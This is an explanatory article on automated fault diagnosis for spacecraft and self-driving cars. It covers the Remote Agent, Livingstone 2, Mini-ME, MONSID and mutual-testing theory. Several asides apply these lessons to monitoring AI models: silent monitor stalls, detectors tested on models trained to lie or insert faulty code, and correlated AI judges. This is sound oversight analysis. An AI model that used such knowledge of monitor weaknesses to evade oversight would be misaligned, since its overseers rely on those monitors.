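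People on the ground found the cause. The executive still accepted simple commands, and Garret remembers asking it for a list of all running processes and what each was waiting for. One process was waiting for something that should already have happened. By late Tuesday afternoon the team had identified the missing critical section, and a ground command stopped the experiment at 4:10 p.m., according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of JPL's statement. Garret remembers that they woke the stalled process and let the run continue, but the reports from the time agree that the run ended there.

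The Remote Agent's telemetry was useful in diagnosing its bug. As Bernard and colleagues explain, it showed that the agent was still running and had neither abandoned the plan nor merely failed to send one command. But people drew those conclusions from the data, and Livingstone had no part in them, so JPL's press release is generous in crediting the agent with supplying "all the clues."

### Why Livingstone could not diagnose it

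Livingstone's model covered 57 components of the probe, including switches, valves and sensors. It did not cover the executive's threads, so no diagnosis could include a stalled thread. The executive had sent a command to thrust and none to stop, and the engine was thrusting. Because the commands, readings and model all agreed, consistency-based diagnosis had no contradiction to start from and would find nothing broken.

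The engine's behavior contradicted only the plan, and the executive, which was responsible for making the probe follow the plan, had stalled. People on the ground could see the problem because they had their own schedule of the agent's expected actions.

A company that uses one AI model to screen the actions of another faces the same difficulty. If the screening program stalls, it raises no alarms, which from the outside looks the same as having nothing to flag. A regular message that the program is running doesn't rule out a stall, since the Remote Agent was running too. The company can learn more by sending the program a known bad example every few minutes and checking from outside that it raises an alarm. The company also has to decide in advance what to do if no alarm comes, for example holding the other model's actions until a person has looked.

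### A known bug and a lost message

The agent had met about 70 percent of its objectives when the first run stopped. The team wrote a patch for the deadlock, and overnight it also designed and tested a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. The project accepted the scenario but declined to send the patch, because nobody had tested it enough. The deadlock had occurred once in thousands of runs, so it was unlikely to recur within six hours, while the risk of a hurried software change was hard to estimate. The team prepared a procedure for completing most of the objectives if the agent stalled again.

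The deadlock didn't return on Friday, May 21, but another problem occurred while the agent was starting the ion engine. The agent sent a preparatory command and waited for confirmation. The engine carried out the command, according to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), but the confirmation never reached the agent, so the agent stopped the start-up and went on with the rest of its plan. Nayak and colleagues call this the correct response to the information it had. But its estimate of the engine's state was now wrong, and the engine produced no thrust that day.

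Bernard and colleagues traced the loss to somewhere between the flight software and the program that passed messages to the agent, but never found the cause. The team had known that the agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending every monitor value at intervals would have corrected the error, but they had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment. A monitor that follows an AI agent through a log of its tool calls has the same weakness. If the log omits a file deletion, the monitor's record of the disk stays wrong until it checks the disk directly.

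The wrong estimate did no harm, and NASA reported that the experiment had met 100 percent of its objectives. The agent didn't need to thrust on Friday to meet them, because it had already run the engine in the first test. The figure means the agent demonstrated each capability on the list at least once. Two real faults still occurred in 35 hours of operation, both in software that Livingstone's model didn't cover.

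### What the tests covered

All four simulated failures were of kinds the engineers had anticipated when they wrote the model. The tests therefore showed that Livingstone could quickly pick the right explanation from a list that contained it, even on a slow flight computer, which was an achievement in 1999. The tests provided little evidence about how Livingstone would handle failures missing from the list.

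The tests on the ground had a similar limit. Bernard and colleagues concluded that they had concentrated on the models of the spacecraft and had tested the underlying programs, including the executive, mostly as a side effect. Even the tests of the models depended on what the testers expected. When testing the planner, they assumed that the probe would need at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. They also generated test cases so that every pair of parameter values appeared together at least once. These tests couldn't reliably find one planning failure because it depended on three values: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of a turn.

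Researchers often test detectors for AI models in much the same way. They train a model to lie or to insert faulty code, then measure how often the detector flags it. A high score is good evidence that the detector works for that behavior but weaker evidence that it works for others, particularly if the same people chose the behavior and designed the detector.

### Model checking before and after the flight

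Before the flight, model checking had found the executive's mistake in a different piece of code. A model checker explores every order in which the steps of several threads can occur, including orders that tests would almost never produce. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied a model checker called SPIN to the core of the executive in 1997, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They took 12 person-weeks to reduce about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and each run of the checker then took at most 20 seconds.

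It led them to five errors, four of which depended on the timing of threads. The developers said they would probably not have found them otherwise. In one of the four, a thread checked for new events, found none and went to sleep, missing an event that arrived between the check and the sleep. Havelund and colleagues recommended a critical section. Two years later, the same mistake in another part of the executive stopped the experiment.

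After the deadlock, the group tried to find the bug without being told where it was. They received the code on a Friday. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the others built a small model of those lines. By Sunday, the model checker had found the deadlock. The test was only partly blind, because the group knew the failure involved communication between two processes, and several members recognized the pattern from 1997. The result is better evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion than that it can find an unknown bug in a large program.

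The 1997 study could not have prevented the failure by itself, because a programmer wrote the faulty code after the study ended. The study was meant to try out the method, and nobody had the job of repeating the check as the software changed.

Model checking applies equally well to the ordinary software around a language model, such as the queue that carries its outputs to a monitor. An engineer can state exactly what that software must never do, such as send an output to the user before the monitor has approved it. Applying model checking to the language model itself is much harder, because nobody has an equally exact definition of a flattering or dishonest answer.

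## Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One, and why missions did not adopt it

The Remote Agent experiment on Deep Space 1 ran for only 35 hours, too short to show how a diagnosis program would perform over months of routine work. NASA ran a longer test with Livingstone 2, a rewrite of Livingstone, on Earth Observing One, an imaging satellite that had been in orbit since November 2000. Hayden, Sweet and colleagues report in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* that the team uploaded the program in early September 2004.

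Livingstone 2 ran on the processor of the satellite's data recorder. The processor executed only about eight million instructions per second, and it also had to run the recorder's own software and an experimental planner from JPL. The diagnostic model covered the recorder and two cameras, the Advanced Land Imager and Hyperion. For each picture, the satellite took a dark image with the camera covers closed, opened the covers, photographed the Earth, closed the covers and took another dark image. Livingstone 2 followed these steps and reported faults to the ground, but it could not command repairs.

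### Ranked explanations

Livingstone 2 keeps several candidate explanations, along with the history of states behind each one, so it can return to one that seemed unlikely at first. It gives each candidate a rank, with lower ranks for more likely explanations. In the tests, a single fault typically had rank 1, and the rank of a candidate with two faults was the sum of their ranks. Adding ranks is a rough substitute for multiplying probabilities, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

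In one test, the team simulated a stuck cover on the Advanced Land Imager. The program returned two candidate diagnoses. Either the cover was stuck closed (rank 1), or both sensors that report its position had failed (rank 2).

Another test showed how new evidence changes the list. The team simulated a broken sensor that always reported the cover as "not fully open". After the command to open the cover, the program listed two possible faults, a broken sensor or a cover stuck halfway, because the readings fit both. Later in the sequence, the satellite commanded the cover to close, and a different sensor reported it fully closed. A cover stuck halfway could not have closed, so only the broken sensor remained on the list. This evidence came from the next routine command, whereas the General Diagnostic Engine would have planned an extra measurement.

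The spacecraft's slow processor limited how many candidate diagnoses Livingstone 2 could look for. In one test, it found one double fault on the ground and a different, equally likely one in orbit. An exhaustive search would have returned both.

### Diagnosis while other parts are changing state

The original Livingstone could not diagnose anything until the whole spacecraft had settled after a command, which may never happen on a satellite that receives commands continually.

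Livingstone 2's model handles this with transient modes. For example, a cover passes through a mode called "opening" between "closed" and "open", and the model places no constraint on the readings during that mode. A timer runs while the cover is in that mode. When the timer expires, the model moves the cover to "open", and a sensor that still reads "closed" contradicts the model. While the timer runs, the program can still diagnose every part that isn't in a transient mode.

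An earlier version of the program, for a proposed rocket plane, had instead withheld the affected readings until the part settled. The software therefore needed a list of which commands affected which readings. On Earth Observing One, changing such a list would have required uploading the software again, which took more than a week. Transient modes let the engineers put this knowledge in the model and leave the software unchanged.

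The drawback is that the program can't detect a fault in a part during its transient mode. The sensors reported every one to four seconds, but the overloaded processor often handled their readings late, so the timers had to allow 8 to 40 seconds. In ground tests, the program missed a simulated fault in a data gate on one camera for a related reason. The satellite commanded the gate on, then off again before the first reading arrived. That reading showed the gate off, as expected, so the program found no contradiction. The team expected it to miss the same fault in orbit.

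### A cover without power

*Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* (Hayden, Sweet and Shulman) uses the camera cover to show how the program finds a root cause. A cover that stays closed after a command to open may be stuck, or its mechanism may have no power. The model includes the power supply as a separate component with its own sensor.

Suppose the satellite switches on the power and commands the cover to open, but the power still reads "disabled" and the cover still reads "closed". A failed power supply explains both readings, because in the model a cover without power can't move. A stuck cover explains only the second reading, so the power sensor would have to be faulty too. The program therefore diagnoses a failed supply. If the cover had opened while the power still read "disabled", the program would instead suspect the power sensor, because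 the supply must have been working for the cover to move.

A system that checks each reading separately would raise two alarms here, one of them for a healthy part. The same can happen with a team of AI agents. If a search tool goes down, every agent that depends on it may fail its task, and a monitor that scores each agent separately will flag them all.

### Sixteen of seventeen scenarios, and 143 days in orbit

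The team defined seventeen test scenarios. Fifteen simulated a fault, one for each fault mode they wanted to cover, and two were normal imaging sequences without faults. As on Deep Space 1, the engineers simulated the faults by altering the readings the program received. The program passed sixteen of the seventeen scenarios.

To pass a fault scenario, the program had to list the simulated fault, though not necessarily first, and every other explanation it listed also had to fit the readings. This is a sensible standard for a tool that advises people, who can investigate more than one possible fault, but it would be too lenient for a program that has to choose a repair by itself.

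After these tests, the program monitored the satellite for at least 143 days, including one run of 55 days. At about 15 image collections a day, that is roughly 2,100 imaging sequences. No real fault occurred in the parts that the model covered. A few components had failed earlier, but the model did not include them.

The program raised two false alarms. One involved the satellite's recorder, which changes mode when the satellite sends pictures to the ground. The program did not yet receive the commands for these transmissions, so it normally ignored them. On one occasion, the satellite began collecting an image before a transmission had ended, and the program detected a change in the recorder that no command it had received could explain.

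The other false alarm came at the end of the 55-day run. In the program's log, the power for a camera's mechanism comes on about 0.3 seconds before the command to switch it on. The satellite had sent the command first, but the processor was fully loaded, and the task that should have passed the command to Livingstone 2 had to wait while a more urgent task delivered the reading.

Hayden and colleagues point out that the program reasoned correctly from the data it received, but operators would still have had to deal with the alarm. Two false alarms in 143 days is about five a year. If the parts in the model had one real failure a year, about five out of six alarms would be false. The team understood what caused both false alarms, so it could probably have lowered the rate.

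The 143 days provide no evidence about how often the program would detect a real fault, because it had none to detect. At one real fault a year, it would take a decade to observe ten. The fifteen simulated faults don't provide this evidence either because, as on Deep Space 1, the engineers had already put all of them in the model.

### The rules that protected the satellite

Throughout the experiment, the satellite's ordinary rule-based fault protection remained responsible for its safety. For example, if the battery's charge fell below 85 percent for three readings in a row, the main computer sent a warning message. If the charge fell below 70 percent, the computer ran a stored sequence of commands that switched off equipment and put the satellite into a safe state.

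The power electronics had a separate processor with its own rules, in case the main computer failed to respond. Its limits were looser, so that it would normally act second. If the battery voltage fell below 25.2 volts, it slowed the charging and set the recorded charge to 50 percent, whatever the true value. It changed the recorded charge because it could not switch off other subsystems itself, and a value of 50 percent would trigger the main computer's rule for doing so.

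This works, but the connection appears in neither rule. An engineer who later lowered the main computer's limit from 70 to 45 percent would have disabled part of the backup without any warning. Hayden and colleagues caution that such implicit links could have severe consequences if nobody manages them properly.

Most of the rules checked a single reading, so they were easy to write and an engineer could verify them by inspection. Operators could also switch off individual rules. For example, one rule responded if the satellite began to turn toward the Sun with its covers open, because sunlight would damage the cameras. The same turn is safe in the Earth's shadow, so operators disabled the rule for that maneuver and enabled it again afterward. If a rule kept raising false alarms, they could leave it off until they had a software fix.

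The same simplicity also causes the weaknesses. A rule that checks one reading can't detect that it contradicts another, so it can't identify a broken sensor. If a power supply fails, rules for many of the devices it feeds may trigger together, and the operators must find the common cause. The rules also don't show when a fault began, or how likely one explanation is compared with another. Engineers can write higher-level rules to identify common causes, but the individual alarms will still go off. Each additional rule takes time to develop and test, so the satellite flew with only some of the rules its engineers wanted.

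These systems can become very large. Dawn, a NASA probe to the asteroid belt, had more than 250 monitors and more than 250 stored command sequences. Its engineers documented them in a spreadsheet and checked the logic with SPIN, the model checker that had found errors in the Remote Agent.

### What Livingstone 2 could not do

Livingstone 2 could cross-check readings and find common causes only in systems whose components each had a small number of distinct modes. The engineers therefore used it to monitor covers and a recorder, and left out attitude control, the power system and Hyperion's cooler, which all vary continuously. Simple rules protected the battery, although the power system would have been one of the best uses for Livingstone 2, because a single power fault causes symptoms in many devices.

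The models also could not describe a part that changes mode without a command, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure. The cameras, which have their own controllers, caused a related problem. When a camera received a command to calibrate its lamps, it carried out a series of internal steps that never appeared on the satellite's data bus. Livingstone 2 could not predict these hidden commands, so the team had to write extra software to supply them.

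Livingstone 2 needed to be given the satellite's state at startup because it could not work this out from the sensors. A wrong starting state would have produced false alarms, so the engineers based the model on the satellite's idle state and wrote the startup procedure to succeed only if the satellite was idle. Starting from a known state allowed the program to continue tracking the satellite when some sensor values were missing.

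Livingstone 2 could detect sudden faults but not slow deterioration, and it could not link one failure to others that it caused, such as a broken regulator whose pressure surge damages a valve downstream. It didn't estimate how serious a fault was or how long the operators had to respond. It kept reporting a failed part until someone shut the program down, even if the part had recovered. The exception was when so many parts failed together that no explanation within the search limits fit the readings. The program then cleared its diagnosis, so operators might have had none in a major emergency.

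Some of these gaps are in the program itself, and its developers planned to address them in a successor, the Hybrid Diagnostic Engine. Others are inherent in the approach. The team wanted to extend the model during the experiment but lacked the resources, and worried that it would become too large for them to test properly. Hayden and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had shown that Livingstone 2 would scale to a very large system better than rules would.

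### The most a perfect diagnoser could be worth

Kurien and R-Moreno (2008), in *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis*, asked why such programs had not caught on. Both had been involved in flying Livingstone and Livingstone 2, so they had reason to want a favorable answer. They found that no project had adopted the technology in operations and that the expected benefits had "not yet come to fruition". In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* (2010), they added that they knew of no spacecraft project that had adopted any other form of model-based diagnosis in operations either.

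Kurien and R-Moreno proposed judging a diagnosis program by how much it would add to a mission, whereas engineers usually judge one by how many faults it can identify. Their method is to take a mission that has already flown and estimate how much more it would have achieved with a perfect diagnosis and recovery system on board, which gives a rough upper limit on the value of any real system. The next step is to identify the events that must occur before a real system provides that value, and use their probabilities to estimate the system's average value.

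An example with invented numbers shows why the result can be small. Suppose a mission lost 30 days of work to faults, but for 18 of those days the engineers already knew the cause and were testing a repair that had to come from the ground. Even a perfect onboard system could have saved at most 12 days. For a real system to save any time, its model must include the fault, the sensors must be able to distinguish that fault from others, and the spacecraft must be able to make the repair by itself. If the chances of these are 80, 70 and 50 percent, the expected saving is 12 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 3.4 days. The mission has to weigh that saving against the cost of building and testing the model and the risk that a wrong diagnosis triggers a harmful repair.

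Kurien and R-Moreno applied their method to the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004. This let them identify the assumptions that had made their expectations wrong. They treat the case as an example of how an honest view of what a technology can do may not match how much it helps its users.

Several things reduced the value of onboard diagnosis on Earth Observing One. The rules already put the satellite into a safe state when its battery ran low. Operators had a ten-minute contact about every three hours, so they could usually begin their own diagnosis the same day. The satellite also had few spare parts, so even after a perfect diagnosis it would rarely have had a backup to switch to. The case for onboard diagnosis is stronger on a distant probe with many backups, particularly during maneuvers that it can't interrupt.

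Missions also prefer methods that have flown before. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory compared two ways of writing fault protection for the mission now called Parker Solar Probe. One used conventional rules, and the other used diagrams of states and transitions, which were easier to review. Both could express everything the mission needed. The diagrams did better in the comparison, but the laboratory kept the rules because of their long flight record. Switching to diagrams would have been a much smaller change than adopting a program that works out diagnoses in flight.

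A company considering a diagnosis system for its AI models could make a similar estimate from its record of past incidents. Faster diagnosis would have saved little time if most of the delay came from retraining a model or testing a fix, but it might have saved a lot if engineers spent weeks looking for the cause, as can happen when several serving faults overlap.

### Mars Polar Lander and the cost of conventional protection

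Supporters of model-based diagnosis often cite Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators believe the jolt from the lander's legs unfolding produced a brief false signal in the sensors that detect touchdown. The software stored the signal. When it began to check for touchdown, 40 meters above the ground, it treated the stored signal as a landing and shut down the engines.

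Hayden and colleagues argue that a model covering both the altitude and the landing legs would have exposed the contradiction, since a spacecraft can't be high above the ground and standing on it at the same time. The program would most likely have diagnosed a faulty sensor, and the lander could have ignored the signal. Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues make the same argument in *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System* (2026).

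The loss of Mars Polar Lander is a good argument for cross-checking readings, but a single rule could have done that. The project had written a requirement to ignore the touchdown sensors above 40 meters, but that requirement was left out of the software requirements. The advantage of a general model is that engineers would probably have included altitude and ground contact in it without foreseeing this failure. However, Livingstone 2 needed delays of 8 to 40 seconds on Earth Observing One, so it could have helped only if it had rejected the false signal well before the lander reached 40 meters.

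Hayden and colleagues also cite Genesis, a NASA capsule that crashed in September 2004 when its parachutes failed to open. This example is weaker, because a diagnosis helps only if the craft can still do something about the fault. They quote the project manager as saying that by the time of launch, nothing could have changed the outcome.

Another argument is that conventional fault protection is itself expensive. A NASA study of five planetary missions found that the cost of fault protection and autonomy had grown significantly on four of them. In response, NASA held a workshop in April 2008, which Newhouse, McDougal and colleagues describe in *Results from the NASA Spacecraft Fault Management Workshop*. One mission team reported that even an experienced engineer struggled to understand how all of the spacecraft's monitors and responses interacted. Other teams had reused fault protection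 from earlier spacecraft to save money, then spent more on adapting it. Engineers found many of the problems only when they tested the hardware and software together, and a planetary mission can rarely postpone its launch to deal with them.

These findings don't clearly favor model-based diagnosis. The workshop concluded that technology was not limiting fault management. Most participants thought the available designs could do what missions needed, although they wanted better tools for visualizing how a system would behave. They attributed the cost growth mainly to unclear requirements, unclear responsibility and too little attention early in the project. In one case, a contractor took "single fault tolerant" to mean that the spacecraft had to survive one error of any kind, while the project team wanted it to survive a spacecraft fault together with an operator error. A diagnosis program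 would not have resolved that misunderstanding, but writing an explicit model early might have, because both sides would have had to state which combinations of faults they meant.

### Mini-ME moves the search to the ground

Livingstone 2 searched for explanations in flight, on a processor that was often fully loaded. Gomez and colleagues at MIT and JPL avoid this search with a program called Mini-ME (Miniature Mode Estimation). The program goes back to a 2001 design, and one of its developers is Brian Williams, who co-wrote the original Livingstone.

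Before the flight, a compiler lists every possible combination of modes, removes those that are physically impossible, and stores the probability of moving from each remaining combination to every other. In flight, the program only has to update its belief in each combination:

*B*(*S*′) = η *P*(*o* | *S*′) Σ *P*(*S*′ | *S*, *u*) *B*(*S*)

*B*(*S*) is the belief in combination *S* before the update, *u* is the command and *o* is the new reading. The sum runs over all combinations *S*, and the constant η makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

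Livingstone treated every reading as correct, whereas this formula allows for some readings to be wrong. Suppose the program assigns a 5 percent probability to a rover's power system being overloaded, and one reading in ten is wrong. One "overloaded" reading raises the probability to 32 percent, and a second raises it to 81 percent if the true state doesn't change in between. One wrong reading therefore can't produce a diagnosis by itself, but the program takes a little longer to respond to a real fault.

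The researchers tested Mini-ME on a simulated power system for Endurance, a proposed lunar rover that would drive at least 2,500 kilometers. They added an unexpected electrical load while the rover was driving, and Mini-ME quickly identified that the load was higher than expected. When one reading in ten was randomly wrong, its estimate wavered briefly but recovered. The researchers also wrote two simplified versions of Livingstone's search and ran them on the same fault. One used a full logic solver. The other used a faster check that can miss some contradictions, which is closer to the method used on Deep Space 1.

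| Method | Computing time | Added memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ME, treating readings as certain | 0.0085 s | 0.24 MB |
| Mini-ME, allowing for wrong readings | 0.054 s | 0.2 MB |
| Search with the faster check | 1.88 s | 1.8 MB |
| Search with the full solver | 6.68 s | 1.8 MB |

Gomez and colleagues report a speedup of two to three orders of magnitude for the version that treats readings as certain. The version that can handle noise was about 35 times faster than one search and 124 times faster than the other.

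The test system was very small, however, with two variables of four modes each and so at most 16 combinations. Ten such variables would allow about a million combinations, and a full table of transitions between them would have about a trillion entries. Physical constraints would remove some of these, but a model the size of Deep Space 1's, with 57 components, would have to be split into parts that the program can track separately. The researchers list scaling and distributing the method as future work. Faster computation would have helped on Earth Observing One, where the overloaded processor caused one of the two false alarms. It doesn't affect the other terms in Kurien and R-Moreno's estimate, such as whether the spacecraft can repair the fault once the cause has been diagnosed.

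### Flight tests since 2010

Model-based diagnosis has flown again since 2010, but no mission appears to have adopted it for routine fault protection. In July 2019 the University of Würzburg launched SONATE, a satellite of about four kilograms that carried a diagnosis program called ADIA-L. Unlike Livingstone, ADIA-L used numerical models. It compared simulated values with measured ones across the whole satellite and followed trends to predict faults. The satellite's main computer could send the program false readings, so the team could test it without breaking anything. According to the university's *ADIA-Light*, the program only detected and analyzed faults, and left repairs to operators on the ground.

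*In-Flight Experience and Operations of the 3U-Mission SONATE* (Schwarz, Balagurin and colleagues, 2022) reports positive results, but the team had to cut back its experiments because the satellite received so few of its commands. In the first weeks, only 5 to 10 percent got through on the better of two radio links. The team suspected interference and tried more transmitter power, which helped little. The biggest improvement came after a long review of the ground software. As on Deep Space 1, people found the software fault that had disrupted a test of automated diagnosis, this time in the part that decoded commands. After the team fixed it, the success rate sometimes reached almost 50 percent.

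SONATE's conventional protection had problems too. The satellite ran slightly colder than its designers expected, and its temperature limits repeatedly triggered safe mode until the operators changed the limits.

JPL and the company Okean Solutions planned another flight test for 2020, on a small satellite called ASTERIA. *On Board Autonomous Health Assessment*, by Mackey, Fesq and colleagues, describes a model of the satellite's attitude control for a diagnosis program called MONSID. The model represents the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, and the sensors that measure their speed as separate components, so the program can distinguish a bad wheel from a bad sensor. MONSID computes each component's outputs from its inputs and also works backward from outputs to inputs, as the diagnosis of the five-part circuit did with an adder.

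JPL lost the satellite before the test. Mackey, Nikora and Kolcio report in *On-Board Autonomous Health Assessment* that the team ran MONSID on a ground testbed and on data that ASTERIA had already sent back. They found several brief, previously unknown faults in that data, including errors in the wheel-speed sensors and moments when the star tracker, a camera that finds the satellite's orientation, locked onto something false. These faults were harmless, but they are better evidence for the method than another simulated failure because they were real.

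The data also showed that the attitude control unit's own model didn't match how the satellite's magnetic coils behaved in the Earth's magnetic field, so the engineers gave MONSID the measured field instead of the predicted one. Without data from the actual satellite, they might have launched a diagnosis program that raised alarms because of an error in its model.

The team suggested using MONSID next in supporting roles, such as helping to test spacecraft before launch, analyzing data on the ground, or running on board without controlling the spacecraft. The team was also building prototypes for Lunar Flashlight, a small lunar probe, and for a spacecraft radio. By 2024, Kolcio, Prather and colleagues were working with JPL on tools to generate and check diagnostic models more quickly, using the design models that engineers already produce for other parts of a spacecraft.

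## Consistency tests between the modules of an AI system

Livingstone and its successors needed a description of how each part behaves. Nobody can write one for a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, because no equation gives the correct output for a picture. But a self-driving car usually has other sensors, such as radar and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. If the radar detects an obstacle where the camera's network reports an empty road, at least one is wrong, and engineers can detect the contradiction without knowing how either module works. Finding out which one is wrong takes more tests. The theory behind such tests dates from the 1960s, when computer engineers wanted the units of a large machine to test one another.

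### How many units it takes to locate a fault

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied systems whose units test one another. A healthy unit always reports correctly on the units it tests, while a faulty unit may report anything. The problem is to identify the faulty units from these reports alone. They proved that identifying up to *t* faulty units in one round of testing requires at least 2*t* + 1 units, each tested by at least *t* others.

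A system of 2*t* units is too small because half of them could be faulty. The healthy half would report the faulty half as faulty, while the faulty half may pass its own members and fail all the others. Swapping the two halves would produce the same reports, so nobody could tell which half is healthy. Each unit also needs at least *t* testers. With fewer, all of its testers might be faulty and there could still be one more fault in the system. No reliable report would then show whether that fault is in the unit itself.

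For one fault, the smallest system has three units. A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A, and each reports 0 for healthy or 1 for faulty:

| Faulty unit | A's report on B | B's report on C | C's report on A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

No pattern of reports fits two rows, so if only one unit is faulty, the reports identify it. In that case, 1, 0, 1 can only mean that A is faulty. The pattern 1, 1, 1 fits no row, so it means that at least two units are faulty. With only two units, each might report the other as faulty, and there would be no way to tell which report was correct.

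The guarantee holds only if no more than one unit is faulty. If A and B are both faulty, A may pass B and B may fail C. C correctly fails A, so the pattern is 0, 1, 1. According to the table, this pattern means C is faulty, but C is the only healthy unit.

### From processors to a self-driving car

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies this theory to self-driving cars. The processors in the original theory all do the same computation, so their outputs are easy to compare, but a car's modules produce different kinds of output, so each pair needs its own test. The module that estimates the car's motion from successive images can reject an image that is too dark. A map can show that the GPS position lies in a lake. Tests can also compare readings over time, since a car's limited braking power restricts how its measured acceleration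 can change.

The example system uses 11 modules to estimate the car's position. Eleven modules would be enough to diagnose five faults, but one module is tested by only two others, which lowers the limit to two. The true limit is one, because the conditions on the number of modules and the number of testers are necessary but not sufficient. A third condition, from later work on multiprocessors, requires every sufficiently large group of modules to test enough modules outside the group.

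This system violates the third condition because too few modules test its position estimates. Two modules estimate the car's absolute position, one from GPS and the other from a map, and a final module combines all the estimates. Suppose the final module and one of the position modules are faulty. The other eight modules test the final module but neither position module, so the position modules are tested only by each other and by the final module, whose reports are now unreliable. If each position module reports the other as faulty, the test results don't show which one is. A designer can find this problem before the car is on the road and add a test where it is needed.

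Antonante and colleagues found that tests across time raise the limit. For a group of three modules that report 100 times a second, connecting three consecutive moments raised it from one fault to three. However, under the theory, a module that stays broken for all three moments counts as three faults, so the higher limit is mostly useful for brief faults.

### Eighteen tests on a simulated car

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone tried the approach on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a driving simulator. They monitored four modules: the obstacle detectors for camera, LiDAR and radar, and a fusion module that combines the three. Each module's output could have three kinds of fault. It could miss an obstacle or include one that didn't exist, place an obstacle more than 2.5 meters from its true position, or misclassify it, for example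 by labeling a cyclist as a car. The four outputs form six pairs, and each pair has one test for each kind of fault, for a total of 18 tests.

The tests are simple. For example, the test for missed obstacles compares only the number of obstacles that two modules report in the area they both cover. If the camera's network misses a pedestrian and also reports a car that isn't there, the two errors cancel out in the count and the test passes.

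A diagnostic graph links each test to the faults that could make it fail. It also includes prior knowledge, in this case the rule that a module is faulty if its output is faulty. The researchers' first algorithm treats each failed test as a conflict and finds the smallest set of faults that includes at least one possible cause of each failure, as in the diagnosis of the five-part circuit. It does not use tests that pass.

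A second algorithm, the factor graph, does use them, and it allows for tests that give wrong results. In the paper's basic model, the probability that a test passes is

*P*(pass) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ)^*f*ᵢ (1 − *a*ᵢ)^(1 − *f*ᵢ)

where *f*ᵢ is 1 if fault *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, *d*ᵢ is the probability that the test detects that fault, and *a*ᵢ is the probability of a false alarm. The product runs over all faults linked to the test. The algorithm then looks for the combination of faults that best fits all 18 results.

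The researchers compared these with two much simpler methods. One marks every module involved in a failed test as faulty. The other uses a fixed ranking of reliability (radar, fusion, LiDAR, camera) and marks the lower-ranked module of each pair as faulty. They ran ten scenarios, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck and an overturned truck in the lane, and applied the tests every 0.3 seconds. This produced 1,650 snapshots, and they kept 165 for the final test. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

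| Method | Locating faults in outputs | Locating faulty modules | Detecting any fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor graph | 96.7 | 83.0 | 76.7 |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.7 | 83.2 | 89.1 |
| Reliability ranking | 94.7 | 85.6 | 89.1 |
| Blame every module involved | 89.1 | 72.1 | 89.1 |

The factor graph was the best at locating faults in outputs. Over all 16 possible faults, 12 in outputs and four in modules, it was right 93.3 percent of the time, or wrong about once per snapshot. The ranking came within a percentage point of that overall and was better than the factor graph at identifying the faulty module. The simple methods were clearly better at detection because they raise an alarm as soon as one test fails, whereas the factor graph sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. An operator could reasonably use the simple rule to detect faults and the factor graph to locate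 them. The factor graph is fast enough for this, since it took less than a millisecond per snapshot.

The number of faults the system can identify with certainty depends on how reliably the tests detect them. If a test always fails when any fault linked to it is present, the limit is five faults. If it may pass only when all of those faults are present, the limit is three. If it may pass when any of them is present, the limit is zero. The last assumption is the most realistic, and the smallest-set algorithm used it in the experiments. With a limit of zero, the diagnosis may still be right most of the time, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

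### A deer that two detectors missed

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera's network didn't, so a test failed and the factor graph correctly attributed the failure to the camera. The alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car, traveling at 8.4 meters per second, needed about 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs with different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

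The car may not need to brake every time the monitor raises an alarm, since the perception system may only have misplaced a vehicle on the far side of a divided highway. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the monitor's diagnosis to construct a plausible alternative version of the scene, and estimates how much more dangerous the planned route would be if that version were true.

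The monitor briefly stopped reporting a fault between its first alarm and the collision. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, but the LiDAR detector missed it too. The camera and LiDAR outputs now matched, since neither showed an obstacle, so every test passed. Antonante and colleagues suggest improving the test by taking into account that an obstacle is unlikely to vanish just because it has left one sensor's view.

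The formula for the factor graph can't represent this situation. If the test has a 90 percent chance of detecting a miss by either detector alone, the formula gives it a 1 percent chance of passing when both miss the deer. The test is actually almost certain to pass, because it compares the two detectors only with each other. The researchers mention the same problem for two image classifiers trained on similar data, which may give the same wrong label.

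### Language models that make the same mistakes

Operators of language models often use other models as judges to grade answers or check an agent's work, and several judges can vote. Under the 2*t* + 1 condition, nine units are enough to identify up to four faulty ones. The faults don't have to be independent as long as no more than *t* units are faulty at once, but shared causes make the number of faulty units much more likely to exceed this limit. If three judges are each wrong 5 percent of the time, at least two are wrong together in about 0.7 percent of cases when their errors are independent, and in 5 percent when they always make the same mistakes.

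Measurements show that real judges are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

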